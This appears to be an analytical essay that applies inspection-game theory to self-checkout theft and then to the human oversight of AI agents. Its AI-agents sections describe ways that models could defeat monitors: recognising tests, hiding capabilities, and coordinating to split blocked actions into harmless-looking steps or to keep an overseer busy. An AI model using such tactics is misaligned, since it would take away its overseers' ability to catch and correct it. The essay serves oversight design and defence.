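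*Strategic misuse* is wrongdoing that adapts to how the checks work. Nobody knows how common it is at self-checkouts. In ECR Retail Loss's 2022 survey, retailers estimated that 48% of their self-checkout losses were malicious, but that can include impulsive thefts by people who haven't studied the checks.

A strategic wrongdoer may keep each act too small to trigger a flag. A flagging threshold designed for honest mistakes is based on the assumption that small problems are unconnected, which is wrong if one person causes many of them on purpose.

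A thief may also wait until the attendant is busy. In the earlier six-lane example, she could watch each machine for about 7% of the time. Honest mistakes happen whether or not she is looking, so she has roughly a 7% chance of seeing one. But a thief who can see her will act while she is facing another customer, when her chance of seeing him is close to zero. The 7% figure therefore overstates her chance of noticing deliberate theft. With nine machines, she is answering flags 90% of the time, so a thief hardly has to wait.

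He may instead add to her load. Six extra flags an hour across the six machines would raise her utilisation from 60% to 70% and cut her observation share from 7% to 5%. The same tactic would work against the reviewer who tires in Turan's simulation.

### The inspection game

Arms control researchers faced this problem long before retailers did. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) considered an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items, such as products from a weapons assembly line or earth tremors that might be nuclear tests. Unlike in ordinary sampling, Dresher had to allow for a country that tampers with the items to make a violation harder to find.

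His work helped start a branch of game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what someone else decides. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys that branch and treats inspection as an extension of statistical testing in which the inspector must use limited resources strategically.

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives the condition under which checks deter. Someone who breaks a rule makes a gain if he gets away with it and pays a penalty if he doesn't. Breaking the rule stops being worthwhile when his chance of getting caught reaches:

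gain / (gain + penalty)

If the gain is 10 and the penalty is 90, the threshold is 10%. In ten attempts he would expect to gain 10 nine times and lose 90 once, for a net gain of zero.

| Gain | Penalty | Chance of getting caught needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 990 | 1% |
| 10 | 90 | 10% |
| 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 10 | 1 | 91% |
| 10 | 0 | 100% |

The last two rows are close to what happens at many self-checkouts. If getting caught only means paying for the item, a thief loses nothing by trying, and the shop has to check almost every customer. Staff who avoid accusing anyone, like the cashiers interviewed by Moradi and colleagues, add no other penalty. On-screen prompts are an easy way to correct mistakes, but a thief who rescans the item when prompted also loses nothing.

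The threshold applies to the chance of being caught, which is lower than the chance of being checked. If audits catch only half of the thieves checked, the shop needs to audit 20% of customers to catch 10% of thieves. A partial audit of five items in a trolley of 50 finds a single unscanned item one time in ten, so the shop would have to audit every customer to catch 10% of thieves who leave one item unscanned.

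More tempting cases also need more checks. If a basket offers a gain of 50 and the penalty is still 90, the chance of getting caught must be 36% to deter misuse. Avenhaus notes that when an inspector divides cases into groups, the group where violations are most profitable should get the most effort, and that violations will still be concentrated there.

### Why the checks have to be unpredictable

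Avenhaus tested the theory against ticket inspections in Munich. Passengers who don't pay save the fare but must pay the fine if an inspector comes, so dodging stops being worthwhile when inspectors check a share of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, inspectors would need to check 5% of passengers. If the fine were no higher than the fare, they would have to check everyone.

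The real inspection rate in Munich roughly matched this rule. The theory also predicts that fines should just cover the cost of the inspectors, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that fines brought in only about half that cost. Avenhaus suggests that regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors in time to avoid them, and that inspectors didn't allow enough for differences in when and how much people travel. More passengers may also have been honest than the model assumes, since it leaves out conscience. An attendant is even easier to recognise than a ticket inspector, because she works in the same few square metres all day.

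A wrongdoer can also keep track of how many checks remain. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends Dresher's game, in which an inspector has fewer inspections than periods to cover and the other side sees each inspection. Suppose a shop can fully audit one of a customer's next three trips. The customer plans to steal once, and the penalty equals the gain. If the shop always audits the first trip, he can steal on the second without risk.

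The shop's best plan is to audit the first trip with a probability of 25%, the second with 25% and the third with 50%. The last trip is the most likely to be audited because an unused audit discourages theft on the earlier trips. This random choice halves what the customer can expect to gain from stealing, compared with an unchecked theft, whichever trip he chooses. He still isn't deterred, because one audit in three trips is too few when the penalty is so small.

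Dropping the fixed quota works better still. If each trip has an independent one-in-three chance of an audit, the shop does one audit on average, as before, but the customer learns nothing by counting. His expected return falls from a half to a third of the value of an unchecked theft. But the shop will sometimes have to do several audits at once, perhaps during a rush.

Some retailers in the 2018 study by ECR Retail Loss audited every customer's first Scan and Go trip. This is a good way to teach people to use the scanner, but it deters nobody on later trips unless those might also be audited.

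The shop also has to keep checking when it finds nothing. Avenhaus shows why in a version of the game where false alarms hurt both the inspector and people who follow the rules. If everyone obeys the rules, inspections produce only false alarms, and the inspector is tempted to stop. Once the inspector stops, people can again gain by breaking the rules. The inspector can solve this by announcing a rate of checking and sticking to it, which game theorists call inspector leadership. In von Stengel's game, an announced random schedule keeps the other side honest as long as any inspections remain.

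If a store manager's random audits have found no theft for three months, that is a poor reason to cancel them. The audits may be deterring theft, or the store may have few thieves. She could only tell which by auditing some stores less than others and comparing their losses.

False accusations also make honesty less rewarding. Suppose a thief gains 10 from stealing and faces a penalty of 90 if caught. If an honest customer has a one-in-ten chance of a false accusation that feels as bad as losing 20, the chance of being caught needed to deter theft rises from 10% to 12% under Avenhaus's formula.

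### Fitting random audits into the overseer's hour

Auditing 10% of customers takes more time than most attendants have. The next table adds random audits to the earlier example, in which each machine raises six flags an hour and each flag takes one minute to handle. It assumes that each machine serves 20 customers an hour, and that a full audit takes two minutes and finds everything.

| Lanes | Customers per hour | Full audits at 10% | Time the audits take | Time left after answering flags | Time then left to watch |
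|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 6 | 12 minutes | 42 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 4 | 80 | 8 | 16 minutes | 36 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 5 | 100 | 10 | 20 minutes | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 6 | 120 | 12 | 24 minutes | 24 minutes | None |
| 8 | 160 | 16 | 32 minutes | 12 minutes | 20 minutes short |

With six machines, flags and audits fill her whole hour. Queues would then grow without limit at busy times, so six is too many in practice. She can oversee four if she is kept busy no more than 70% of the time.

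With eight machines she could audit only six of the 160 customers, even if she never watched anyone. A less than 4% chance of being audited would deter someone with a gain of 10 only if the penalty were above about 257, which the shop could hardly impose over a packet of ham.

If the penalty rose from 90 to 190, a 5% chance would be enough, and audits at six machines would take 12 minutes an hour instead of 24. Few shops will prosecute over small items, but they can withdraw a service. Respondents in the 2018 study described Scan and Go as a privilege that the retailer can restrict. This threat only works if the retailer knows who the customer is, and some retailers barely checked. One said anybody could walk in and pick up a scanner, and another required a loyalty card but never verified the address, so a customer who loses access under one name could return under another.

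Retailers also save time by choosing whom to audit. In the 2022 survey, 64% of those using or trialling Scan and Go had deployed software that selects customers using factors such as earlier audits, scanning times and expensive items. Most of the 29 respondents who named a best measure chose this software, but they were probably relying on experience, since ECR Retail Loss warns that the ratings may not rest on any verifiable evaluation.

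Using software to select customers finds more errors per audit, but selection is another kind of flag, and customers who don't fit the pattern escape it. Suppose the attendant with six machines spends eight of her 12 audits on customers the software picks and four on the other 112, chosen at random. Those 112 each face a one-in-28 chance of an audit, which deters theft only if the penalty is at least 27 times the gain. That is still much better than no chance. Only 15% of the Scan and Go retailers were trialling or planning random full audits, which ECR Retail Loss calls the most reliable way to measure abuse.

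An attendant who can rescan 50 items could check everything in one trolley of 50 or five items in each of ten trolleys. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* analyses a similar choice for an inspector covering two countries. The inspector should concentrate on one country, chosen at random, if extra effort there brings increasing returns, and spread the effort over both if it brings diminishing returns.

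Short random checks of trolleys work better than full audits against people who take a lot, as long as stopping a customer is quick. If each trolley contains one unscanned item, ten short checks and one full audit each catch one thief on average. If each contains five, the short checks catch about four thieves and the full audit still catches one. If each check takes a minute to start, ten checks take ten minutes in addition to the scanning.

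### Exit gates and display screens

When it works, an exit gate checks every customer without taking the attendant's time. Retail Gazette's *As shoplifting soars, will self-checkout barriers become the norm?* describes two kinds in British supermarkets. At Sainsbury's the customer scans a receipt to get out, while at Morrisons the gate opens automatically once the system registers a transaction.

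Because the gate checks everyone, it can work even without a penalty. Anyone who hasn't paid has to go back, whether they forgot or hoped to leave without paying. But the gate confirms only that the customer has paid for something, so it does little about an unscanned item in a bag of scanned ones. A receipt that won't scan also gives the attendant another flag to check.

One retailer in Hopkins's study had 28% fewer walkaways after it introduced exit gates, according to the University of Leicester. The Grocer adds that store losses fell by 0.3% to 0.4% of sales over 12 months.

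Fewer walkaways can probably explain only a small part of that improvement. In ECR Retail Loss's walkaway survey of 18 retailers, those that measured the losses typically put them at 0.3% to 0.7% of self-checkout sales. Self-checkout takes about 41% of sales in the stores that have it, so walkaways would cost 0.12% to 0.29% of all sales. Cutting them by 28% would save 0.03% to 0.08% of all sales. This retailer may have had far more walkaways than most, as some store formats do, or the gates may have deterred other kinds of theft. The store may also have changed something else that year.

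Personal display screens, which show customers live video of themselves as they scan, reduced losses by 12% in Hopkins's study. In 2018 ECR Retail Loss had found no evidence either way on whether they worked, though by 2022 about four in ten retailers had them. Mortimer and Dootson (2021) describe a trial at the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, and explain that the screens show customers they are being watched and prompt them to think about any impulse to cheat.

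A screen by itself can only deter theft, either by making customers think they are more likely to get caught or by making them less willing to steal whatever the risk. Only the first effect matters in the inspection game, and it should fade if regular thieves learn that nobody acts on the video. Still, the 12% for screens is slightly more than the 9% that retailers saved with technology that detects missed scans. The figures are too close, and the circumstances too uncertain, to rank one above the other, but they suggest that making customers feel watched can matter about as much as detection.

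### Thieves who move, and studies that can't tell

A control that reduces one kind of theft may lead thieves to switch to another kind or to another shop. Criminologists call this displacement. Suppose gates reduce a store's walkaways from 100 to 72 a month. If ten of those 28 thefts move to the shop across the road and eight take another form in the same store, the gates have prevented only the other ten.

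Convenience Store reports that some retailers in Hopkins's study predict customers will respond to new technology by finding new ways round it. It also notes that most systems for detecting missed scans are not built to catch walkaways. Nobody in the study seems to have measured whether customers do change their methods.

American figures are consistent with displacement but don't establish it. O'Bannon (2026), in *Retail Theft Evolves as Shoplifting Declines but Fraud Schemes Evolve*, reports a survey in which retailers had 12.4% fewer shoplifting incidents in 2025 than in 2024, while other theft by outsiders and fraud rose. The same people may have changed their methods, but fraud might have grown anyway, and the people committing it may never have shoplifted. The survey covered 66 retail companies, according to Chain Drug Review's *Retail crime shifts from shoplifting to fraud, NRF finds*.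 Sensormatic, a security supplier, sponsored it.

Even without displacement, a fall in losses after a retailer installs gates can mislead. Retailers are likely to install them first in the stores with the highest losses. Imagine 100 stores that each lose 1% of sales in the long run, with some variation from year to year. If the ten worst lost 1.3% last year through bad luck, they will probably lose about 1% this year even without gates. A retailer that installed gates in those ten stores would then credit them with an improvement of 30 basis points, the lower end of the range reported by The Grocer.

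A retailer could avoid most of this by choosing at random which stores get gates first. It would then compare all losses, not only walkaways, between those stores and the ones still waiting, and include nearby branches in case thieves had moved there. The comparison should run for more than a few months, because thieves need time to learn what has changed. Hopkins's study calls for more rigorous measurement of self-checkout losses, as Retail Customer Experience reports. Until retailers do this, the 28% and 12% results are promising, but the long-term effect on deliberate theft is unknown.

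### What changes with AI agents

The inspection game assumes that the inspector's opponent wants something, dislikes the penalty and can estimate the risk of being caught. This is a fair description of an employee who misuses the company's agents, since the company can dismiss him. The threat of a penalty is weaker against an outsider who hides instructions in a document for an agent to read, because the company may never identify him.

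It is unclear what would count as a penalty for the agent itself. The company can end a session or retrain the model, but neither is a deterrent unless the prospect affects how the model acts. Without an effective penalty, the formula requires checking every action that could do serious harm, the same result as for a thief who only has to pay for the item. Random audits are still worth doing because the company can retrain the model to remove any bad behaviour it finds, but it can't count on audits to prevent that behaviour in the first place.

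A model may recognise a test, as Munich's fare dodgers recognised the inspectors. In a report on research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call for evaluations that still work when a model can tell that it is being tested and may hide what it can do. If a model can tell, a low rate of harm in obvious tests is weak evidence about how it behaves in ordinary work.

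Lanes that run copies of one model can also fail together. Twenty shoppers decide separately whether to steal, but twenty copies may all have learned the same bad behaviour. Suppose each copy attempts a harmful action, and an automated check misses 17% of such actions. If the actions are all different, three or four will get through on average. If they are identical and the check always treats identical actions alike, there is an 83% chance that none gets through and a 17% chance that all twenty do. The average is the same, but a company that can survive four failures may not survive twenty.

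Shared behaviour can help the overseer. If every copy does the same thing in every run, reading a single run will reveal it, and one correction will fix all the lanes. But a random audit will probably miss a behaviour that every copy has learned but that appears only in rare circumstances. When those circumstances arise in several lanes at once, the behaviour will cause harm in all of them.

Agents may also coordinate, so a company that treats each one as an independent lane should test whether they can reach one another. Coordination can defeat checks that look at one lane at a time. Several agents could each take a harmless-looking step towards a result that the check would block if one agent attempted it alone, or one agent could keep the overseer busy with requests while another acts. In terms of von Stengel's game, the agents could pool what they know about when inspections happen. Bengio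 and colleagues recommend monitoring groups of agents together and having testers attack multi-agent systems, but they say these practices are less mature than those for single agents.

### What a company can do with an agent and a shop can't do with a customer

A company has far more power over an agent than a shop has over a customer, even though these differences make agents look harder to supervise than shoppers. The company can record every command an agent runs and every file it changes. Unlike a shop, it can also rerun the same task from a saved starting point with one condition changed, such as removing visible supervision, to see whether the agent behaves differently.

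Complete logs remove two weaknesses of random audits. The company can choose which runs to read after they have finished, so an agent cannot recognise an inspector or count inspections. If the log also links each action to the employee who requested it, he knows that the evidence will last. Avenhaus describes a game in which a thorough inspection at the end of the year is certain to find any violation. If the penalty exceeds everything a potential violator could gain before then, he obeys the rules even without earlier inspections. Bengio and colleagues accordingly include traceable identity and auditability among their ten principles for managing agents.

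But a log helps only if someone reads it. Reading a random 10% of the output of one agent that works continuously would take 36 to 54 minutes of every hour at the reading speeds given earlier. With five agents, an overseer who did nothing else could read only 2% or 3% of the output. Software therefore has to do most of the reading, and Bengio and colleagues warn that when AI oversees AI, people may struggle to verify the oversight itself. Replays have limits too, since a model may not answer the same way twice and the outside world may have changed. Logs and replays also can't undo some kinds of harm, such as a leaked password.

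Restricting what an agent can reach avoids some of these problems because it prevents harm without anyone needing to notice it. A company can give an agent only the files and tools its task requires, a principle called least privilege. It can also block irreversible actions until a person or an automated check approves them. If an agent can't reach the live database, nobody needs to audit it for deleting records there. One person can therefore safely oversee more agents when each can do little damage, provided that testers have tried to break the restrictions, both with single agents and with several working together.

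## Setting a ratio and verifying it in operation

A manager who calculates that one attendant can oversee five machines has a number to stay below, but she still doesn't know what the attendant will miss. She has to find the right ratio by trial.

### Adding one lane at a time

1. **Fix the limits first.** Before the trial, the manager writes down the longest acceptable wait and the lowest acceptable detection rate, with separate rates for problems that the system flags and problems that it doesn't. If she sees the results first, she will be tempted to choose limits that the machines she has already bought can meet.
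2. **Start low.** Two or three lanes is a sensible start if the calculation allows five.
3. **Measure at the busiest hour.** She records waits, plants harmless test events, and fully audits some baskets or agent runs chosen at random.
4. **Add one lane if the results show that both limits hold.** If she has too few results to tell, she should keep testing at the same number.
5. **Stop when either limit fails,** and go back to the last number that met both.
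6. **Repeat after any important change,** such as new detection software, a different flagging threshold, new staff or a new AI model.

Adding lanes singly matters because one more machine can more than double the average wait, as the ninth did in the earlier example.

Stores may also not keep to a ratio set by head office. The people ECR Retail Loss interviewed in 2018 considered supervision the most important control on fixed machines, but found it hard to make stores comply. The group recommends giving store teams clear figures on the cost of self-checkout losses, so they understand why the maximum number of machines matters.

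### Why the limits must hold at the busiest hour

The attendant with three machines can keep all of them in view whenever she isn't answering a flag. Flags normally take up 18 minutes of her hour, so she notices 70% of quick thefts. When a rush doubles the number of flags, they take up 36 minutes and she notices 40%.

Suppose thefts are twice as frequent in the two rush hours of a ten-hour day as in the other eight, and the attendant notices 60% of thefts over the whole day. That average would satisfy a shop that wanted her to notice at least half, even though she notices only 40% during the rush, which is when a thief who knows the shop will come.

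The shop could give her two machines during the two-hour rush and three at other times. With two, she would notice 60% even at the higher flag rate. Alternatively, the shop could keep all three open and send a second attendant during the rush.

The same applies to waiting times. A limit such as "19 in 20 flags answered within two minutes in the busiest hour" is much stricter than an average of two minutes over the day, and closer to what a waiting customer cares about.

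### Planting tests among real work

A *seeded test* is a harmless event planted to measure whether the overseer notices it. The best-known example is threat image projection, airport security software that adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener reports the threat or clears the bag, the software reveals that it was a test. Airports plant these images because real bombs are too rare for them to measure detection by waiting for one.

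A shop can test an attendant by having someone the attendant doesn't know pose as a customer and leave an item unscanned. Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers was a seeded test of whether people read the AI agent requests they approve. To measure whether an overseer also notices problems that nobody flags, a company would have to plant a mistake in work that an agent reports as finished.

Tests may improve detection as well as measure it, because people miss a smaller share of threats when threats are more common. Wolfe's group reduced misses by using bursts of frequent targets, although the bursts also increased false alarms.

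Feedback could do harm when targets are rare. In the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, it made people even more inclined to answer "nothing there", presumably because it kept confirming that there was nothing to find. A company that tells overseers their results should therefore also plant enough tests to make harmful cases seem less rare.

These tests need not take much time. In the earlier example of 10,000 agent actions, only eight of 508 flags were correct, or one in 63. If the company planted 24 harmful requests among them, 32 of 532 would be worth refusing, or one in 17. At a minute each, the tests would add 24 minutes to eight and a half hours of reviewing. But the experiments used pictures and video, so how much the tests would help someone approving commands is a guess.

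If frequent tests improve attention, the results apply only while the tests continue. If a company tests heavily for a month and then stops, detection may fall without any tests to reveal the drop. The company should keep testing at the rate it used to set the ratio.

### When staff can recognise a test

If staff can recognise a test, the company would record excellent detection but learn nothing about how well they detect real threats. An attendant who knows the test shopper's face can catch him every time without watching anyone else. An airport screener may recognise a pistol image that has been inserted into scans many times, and a developer may spot a planted command because it has nothing to do with her task.

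Knowing that tests happen does little to distort overseers' results. Anthropic's testers knew that someone was evaluating them and still approved most of the dangerous commands. Results become misleading when overseers can tell which event is the test. A manager can check whether they can by comparing results on familiar tests with results on new ones. If attendants catch 90% of a regular test shopper's attempts and 50% of a newcomer's, the 50% is the better estimate of how they perform with real customers.

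An attendant who offers to rescan the test shopper's bag has passed, because cashiers often avoid accusing a customer and offer help instead. If a failed test costs an attendant wages, attendants will warn each other when they spot the test shopper.

### How many tests it takes

An overseer who misses 5% of harmful events has a 95% chance of passing each test and a 4.6% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of passing 60 in a row. If she passes 60 in a row, the manager can be 95% confident that her true miss rate is below about 5%. After n tests with no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

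| Tests, with no misses | The true miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

Five passed tests are very weak evidence that an overseer is reliable, because someone who misses one event in five still has about a one-in-three chance of passing all five.

If the manager demands a perfect score, good overseers will often fail. Someone who misses only 2% of events has a 30% chance of getting through 60 tests without a miss. The manager can instead allow one miss in 93 tests or two in 124 and still be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below 5%. With 124 tests, the good overseer's chance of passing rises to 55%. The manager must choose the number of tests in advance, since anyone who keeps testing will eventually get a good result by chance.

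No attendant will notice 95% of unflagged thefts, so a shop needs a lower limit for those. To show that she notices more than half, about 40 tests will probably be enough if she notices 70% (this gives an 80% chance of showing it at 95% confidence). If she notices 60%, it takes about 160 tests, and if she notices 55%, about 620. Because so many tests are needed when detection is close to the limit, a shop can't practically find the exact number of machines at which it falls below. The shop will have to settle for a ratio at which she passes comfortably, which may be one machine fewer than she could manage.

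A chain can collect results faster by pooling tests across stores. Thirty similar stores need only two tests each to reach 60. But the combined figure describes the average store, and a single store where nobody watches the machines would hardly change it.

### Signs that oversight is failing

Between rounds of tests, the manager can look for early warning signs in ordinary records. Most of these signs also have an innocent explanation, so they should check before changing anything.

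| Sign | What to check | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals get faster | Whether the overseer also rushes the hard requests | Cut lanes, or let an automated check handle routine requests |
| The overseer approves nearly everything | Whether she refuses planted harmful requests | Remove low-value requests and show the effects of the rest |
| Attendants clear more alerts remotely | Full audits of baskets they cleared this way | Require a visit for suspected missed scans |
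| Waits get longer | The busiest ten minutes | Add an overseer, close lanes or slow the agents |
| Full audits find far more than flags do | Whether the system missed the errors or the overseer waved them through | Improve detection in the first case, and reduce her workload or retrain her in the second |

Near-total approval is the easiest sign to misread because most requests are safe. Ordering an overseer to refuse more would only create false alarms. Decision time is more informative than the approval rate, provided the company records it by type of request. Hossain and colleagues found that volunteers took a median of 39 seconds when they had the user's instructions and a log to read, so an overseer who decides similar cases in three seconds is probably not reading the material.

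Closing a self-checkout machine gives the attendant fewer places to watch, but if the other machines have spare capacity, the same customers will use them and raise the same number of flags. To reduce her flags, the shop has to send some customers elsewhere, usually by opening a staffed till.

Agents are easier to slow down. A company can set its software to keep agents from starting new tasks while two requests are waiting, or to pause them at a safe point until the overseer catches up. This delays the work but doesn't leave anyone standing in a queue.

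### Laws that fix a number

As far as its officials knew, Long Beach, California, was the first city to require a ratio of staff to self-checkout machines. The council first considered one employee for every two machines. The city manager, Modica (2025), offered three or four machines per employee as milder options in *Grocery Store and Drug Retail Establishment Staffing Requirements Item Follow Up*, but gave no evidence that favoured any of these numbers. The city had no local data on theft at self-checkouts, partly because no standard reporting system separates crimes by how a shop is staffed. Reported shoplifting had risen from 1,705 cases in 2023 to 2,519 in 2024, but was falling again by spring 2025.

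The Long Beach council settled on three lanes per employee. According to California Employment Law Report's *Long Beach Cracks Down on Self-Checkout* (2025), the ordinance took effect on 21 September 2025 and covers drug stores and larger food stores. It also requires at least one open staffed till and limits self-checkout purchases to 15 items. Customers and employees can sue over violations. The penalty starts at $100 per employee per day and rises by $100 a day to a maximum of $1,000. If a court counted every employee in a store of 80, the store would owe $8,000 for the first day and $80,000 for the tenth.

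Many stores responded by switching the machines off. Days after the ordinance took effect, KABC's *Self-checkout at some Long Beach stores closed due to new staffing ordinance* (2025) reported that four Vons supermarkets could not run their self-checkout machines. Almost a year later, the city surveyed 13 store managers and company representatives. Ten said they had closed self-checkout completely, and the other three said they had restricted it, according to Long Beach Post's *Why self-checkout lanes have been closing*.

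The closures don't show that a ratio of one to three is unworkable. Stores complained at least as much about the other rules, such as the 15-item limit, which is complicated to apply when bottle deposits and individual pieces of fruit register as separate items. They also worried about lawsuits, and companies that dislike a law have reason to stress its drawbacks. The stores said customers faced longer queues, while labour groups said their members had less work and stores were safer. The Long Beach Post gives no figures on theft. Because most of the machines were closed, Long Beach provides little evidence on how well one person watches three of them.

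Other places have copied the number, though not always the same rule:

- NYC Council (2026) describes a New York City bill, introduced in March, that would require one employee for every three machines in pharmacies and food stores and cap purchases at 15 items. A city department would enforce it. Rosenquist and Stilley listed the bill as still pending in July.
- San Francisco's proposal, which Hughes (2026), in *SF supe proposes ordinance*, reported in October, would require one cashier for every three machines.
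- City of Costa Mesa's *Self-Checkout Ordinance* gives stores 15 days to correct a violation before anyone can sue, and the council will review the effects in 2027. The city's summary of the requirements mentions no ratio, although Rosenquist and Stilley report one to three.

As introduced, Rhode Island General Assembly's *Restrictions on Self-Service Checkout Stations Act* (2026) would have let one employee monitor no more than two machines, but legislators dropped that limit. The final law frees anyone monitoring machines from other duties, but a store with 12 machines and the required four staffed tills could still leave all 12 machines to one attendant. The law also waives the ratio of staffed tills to machines before 8 a.m. and after 8 p.m. This recognises that busy hours need more staff, but the time of day is only a rough guide to when a particular store is busy.

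### A European law without a number

The European Union's AI Act takes the opposite approach. Its *Article 14* requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, override its output, stop it safely and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, but the article does not limit how many systems one person may oversee.

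The one number it contains is a minimum of two competent people, who must separately confirm a remote biometric identification, such as a match from a face-recognition camera, before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Even this rule doesn't limit how many identifications those two people may check in an hour.

Article 14 does not apply yet because an amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the EU's rules for high-risk systems (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products (Council of the EU, *Timeline*).

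Even then, it will leave out many of the agents discussed here. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain that an agent counts as high-risk only if it is part of certain regulated products or has an intended use in a listed area, such as access to education. A coding agent that repairs a website would probably not qualify. They also find that the company building a system must design for oversight and specify measures, but the company using it has little clear duty to carry them out, beyond assigning competent people with the training and authority to act. Yet the company using the system decides how many lanes each person gets.

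Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the required controls suit agents at all. A stop button helps only if someone can tell in time that they should press it, and undoing an agent's work requires a safe state to return to. Overseeing several lanes makes the first problem worse, because a person may be reading one agent's output when another needs stopping.

### A fixed number or a performance test

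Anyone can check a fixed ratio of staff to machines. A customer in Long Beach can count both in a few seconds and sue if the ratio is wrong, but she could never sue over a miss rate. This matters to a city with little money for inspectors. Modica estimated that city enforcement would require three to five more employees and $500,000 to $1 million, and his staff strongly preferred private lawsuits.

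But the legal ratio is the same however much work the machines create. A shop breaks the law if a skilled attendant oversees four machines that rarely need attention, even though it could have an untrained attendant oversee fewer machines that flag every second customer. Buying better detection equipment doesn't allow a retailer to run more lanes per attendant, so the law gives it no reason to buy that equipment.

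A performance test would instead set a maximum miss rate and a maximum wait, and let the company choose how to meet them. It fits the work better but takes far more effort to check. To run 60 tests at each of the 13 surveyed stores, Long Beach would need 780 visits, all at busy times. An inspector making four visits a day would need 195 working days, long enough for attendants to start recognizing him. The stores could run the tests themselves, but they would have an interest in making the tests easy.

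For shops, the best compromise is probably a low fixed limit on lanes per attendant, which a retailer may exceed if independent tests show that its attendants still notice enough. Small shops could follow the limit without testing, and large chains could spread the cost of testing over many stores.

A fixed number works much less well for AI agents, because a company can change what it counts as a lane. One main agent can direct 20 others, so a limit of three agents per person could cover three programs or more than 60. Testing also takes far less effort. Software can plant a harmful request in an ordinary session, so no inspector has to travel, and 60 tests might take an hour or two of one overseer's time, spread over several weeks. A regulator could reasonably ask a company with hundreds of overseers for their miss rates at the busiest hour, and ask an outside body to design the tests.
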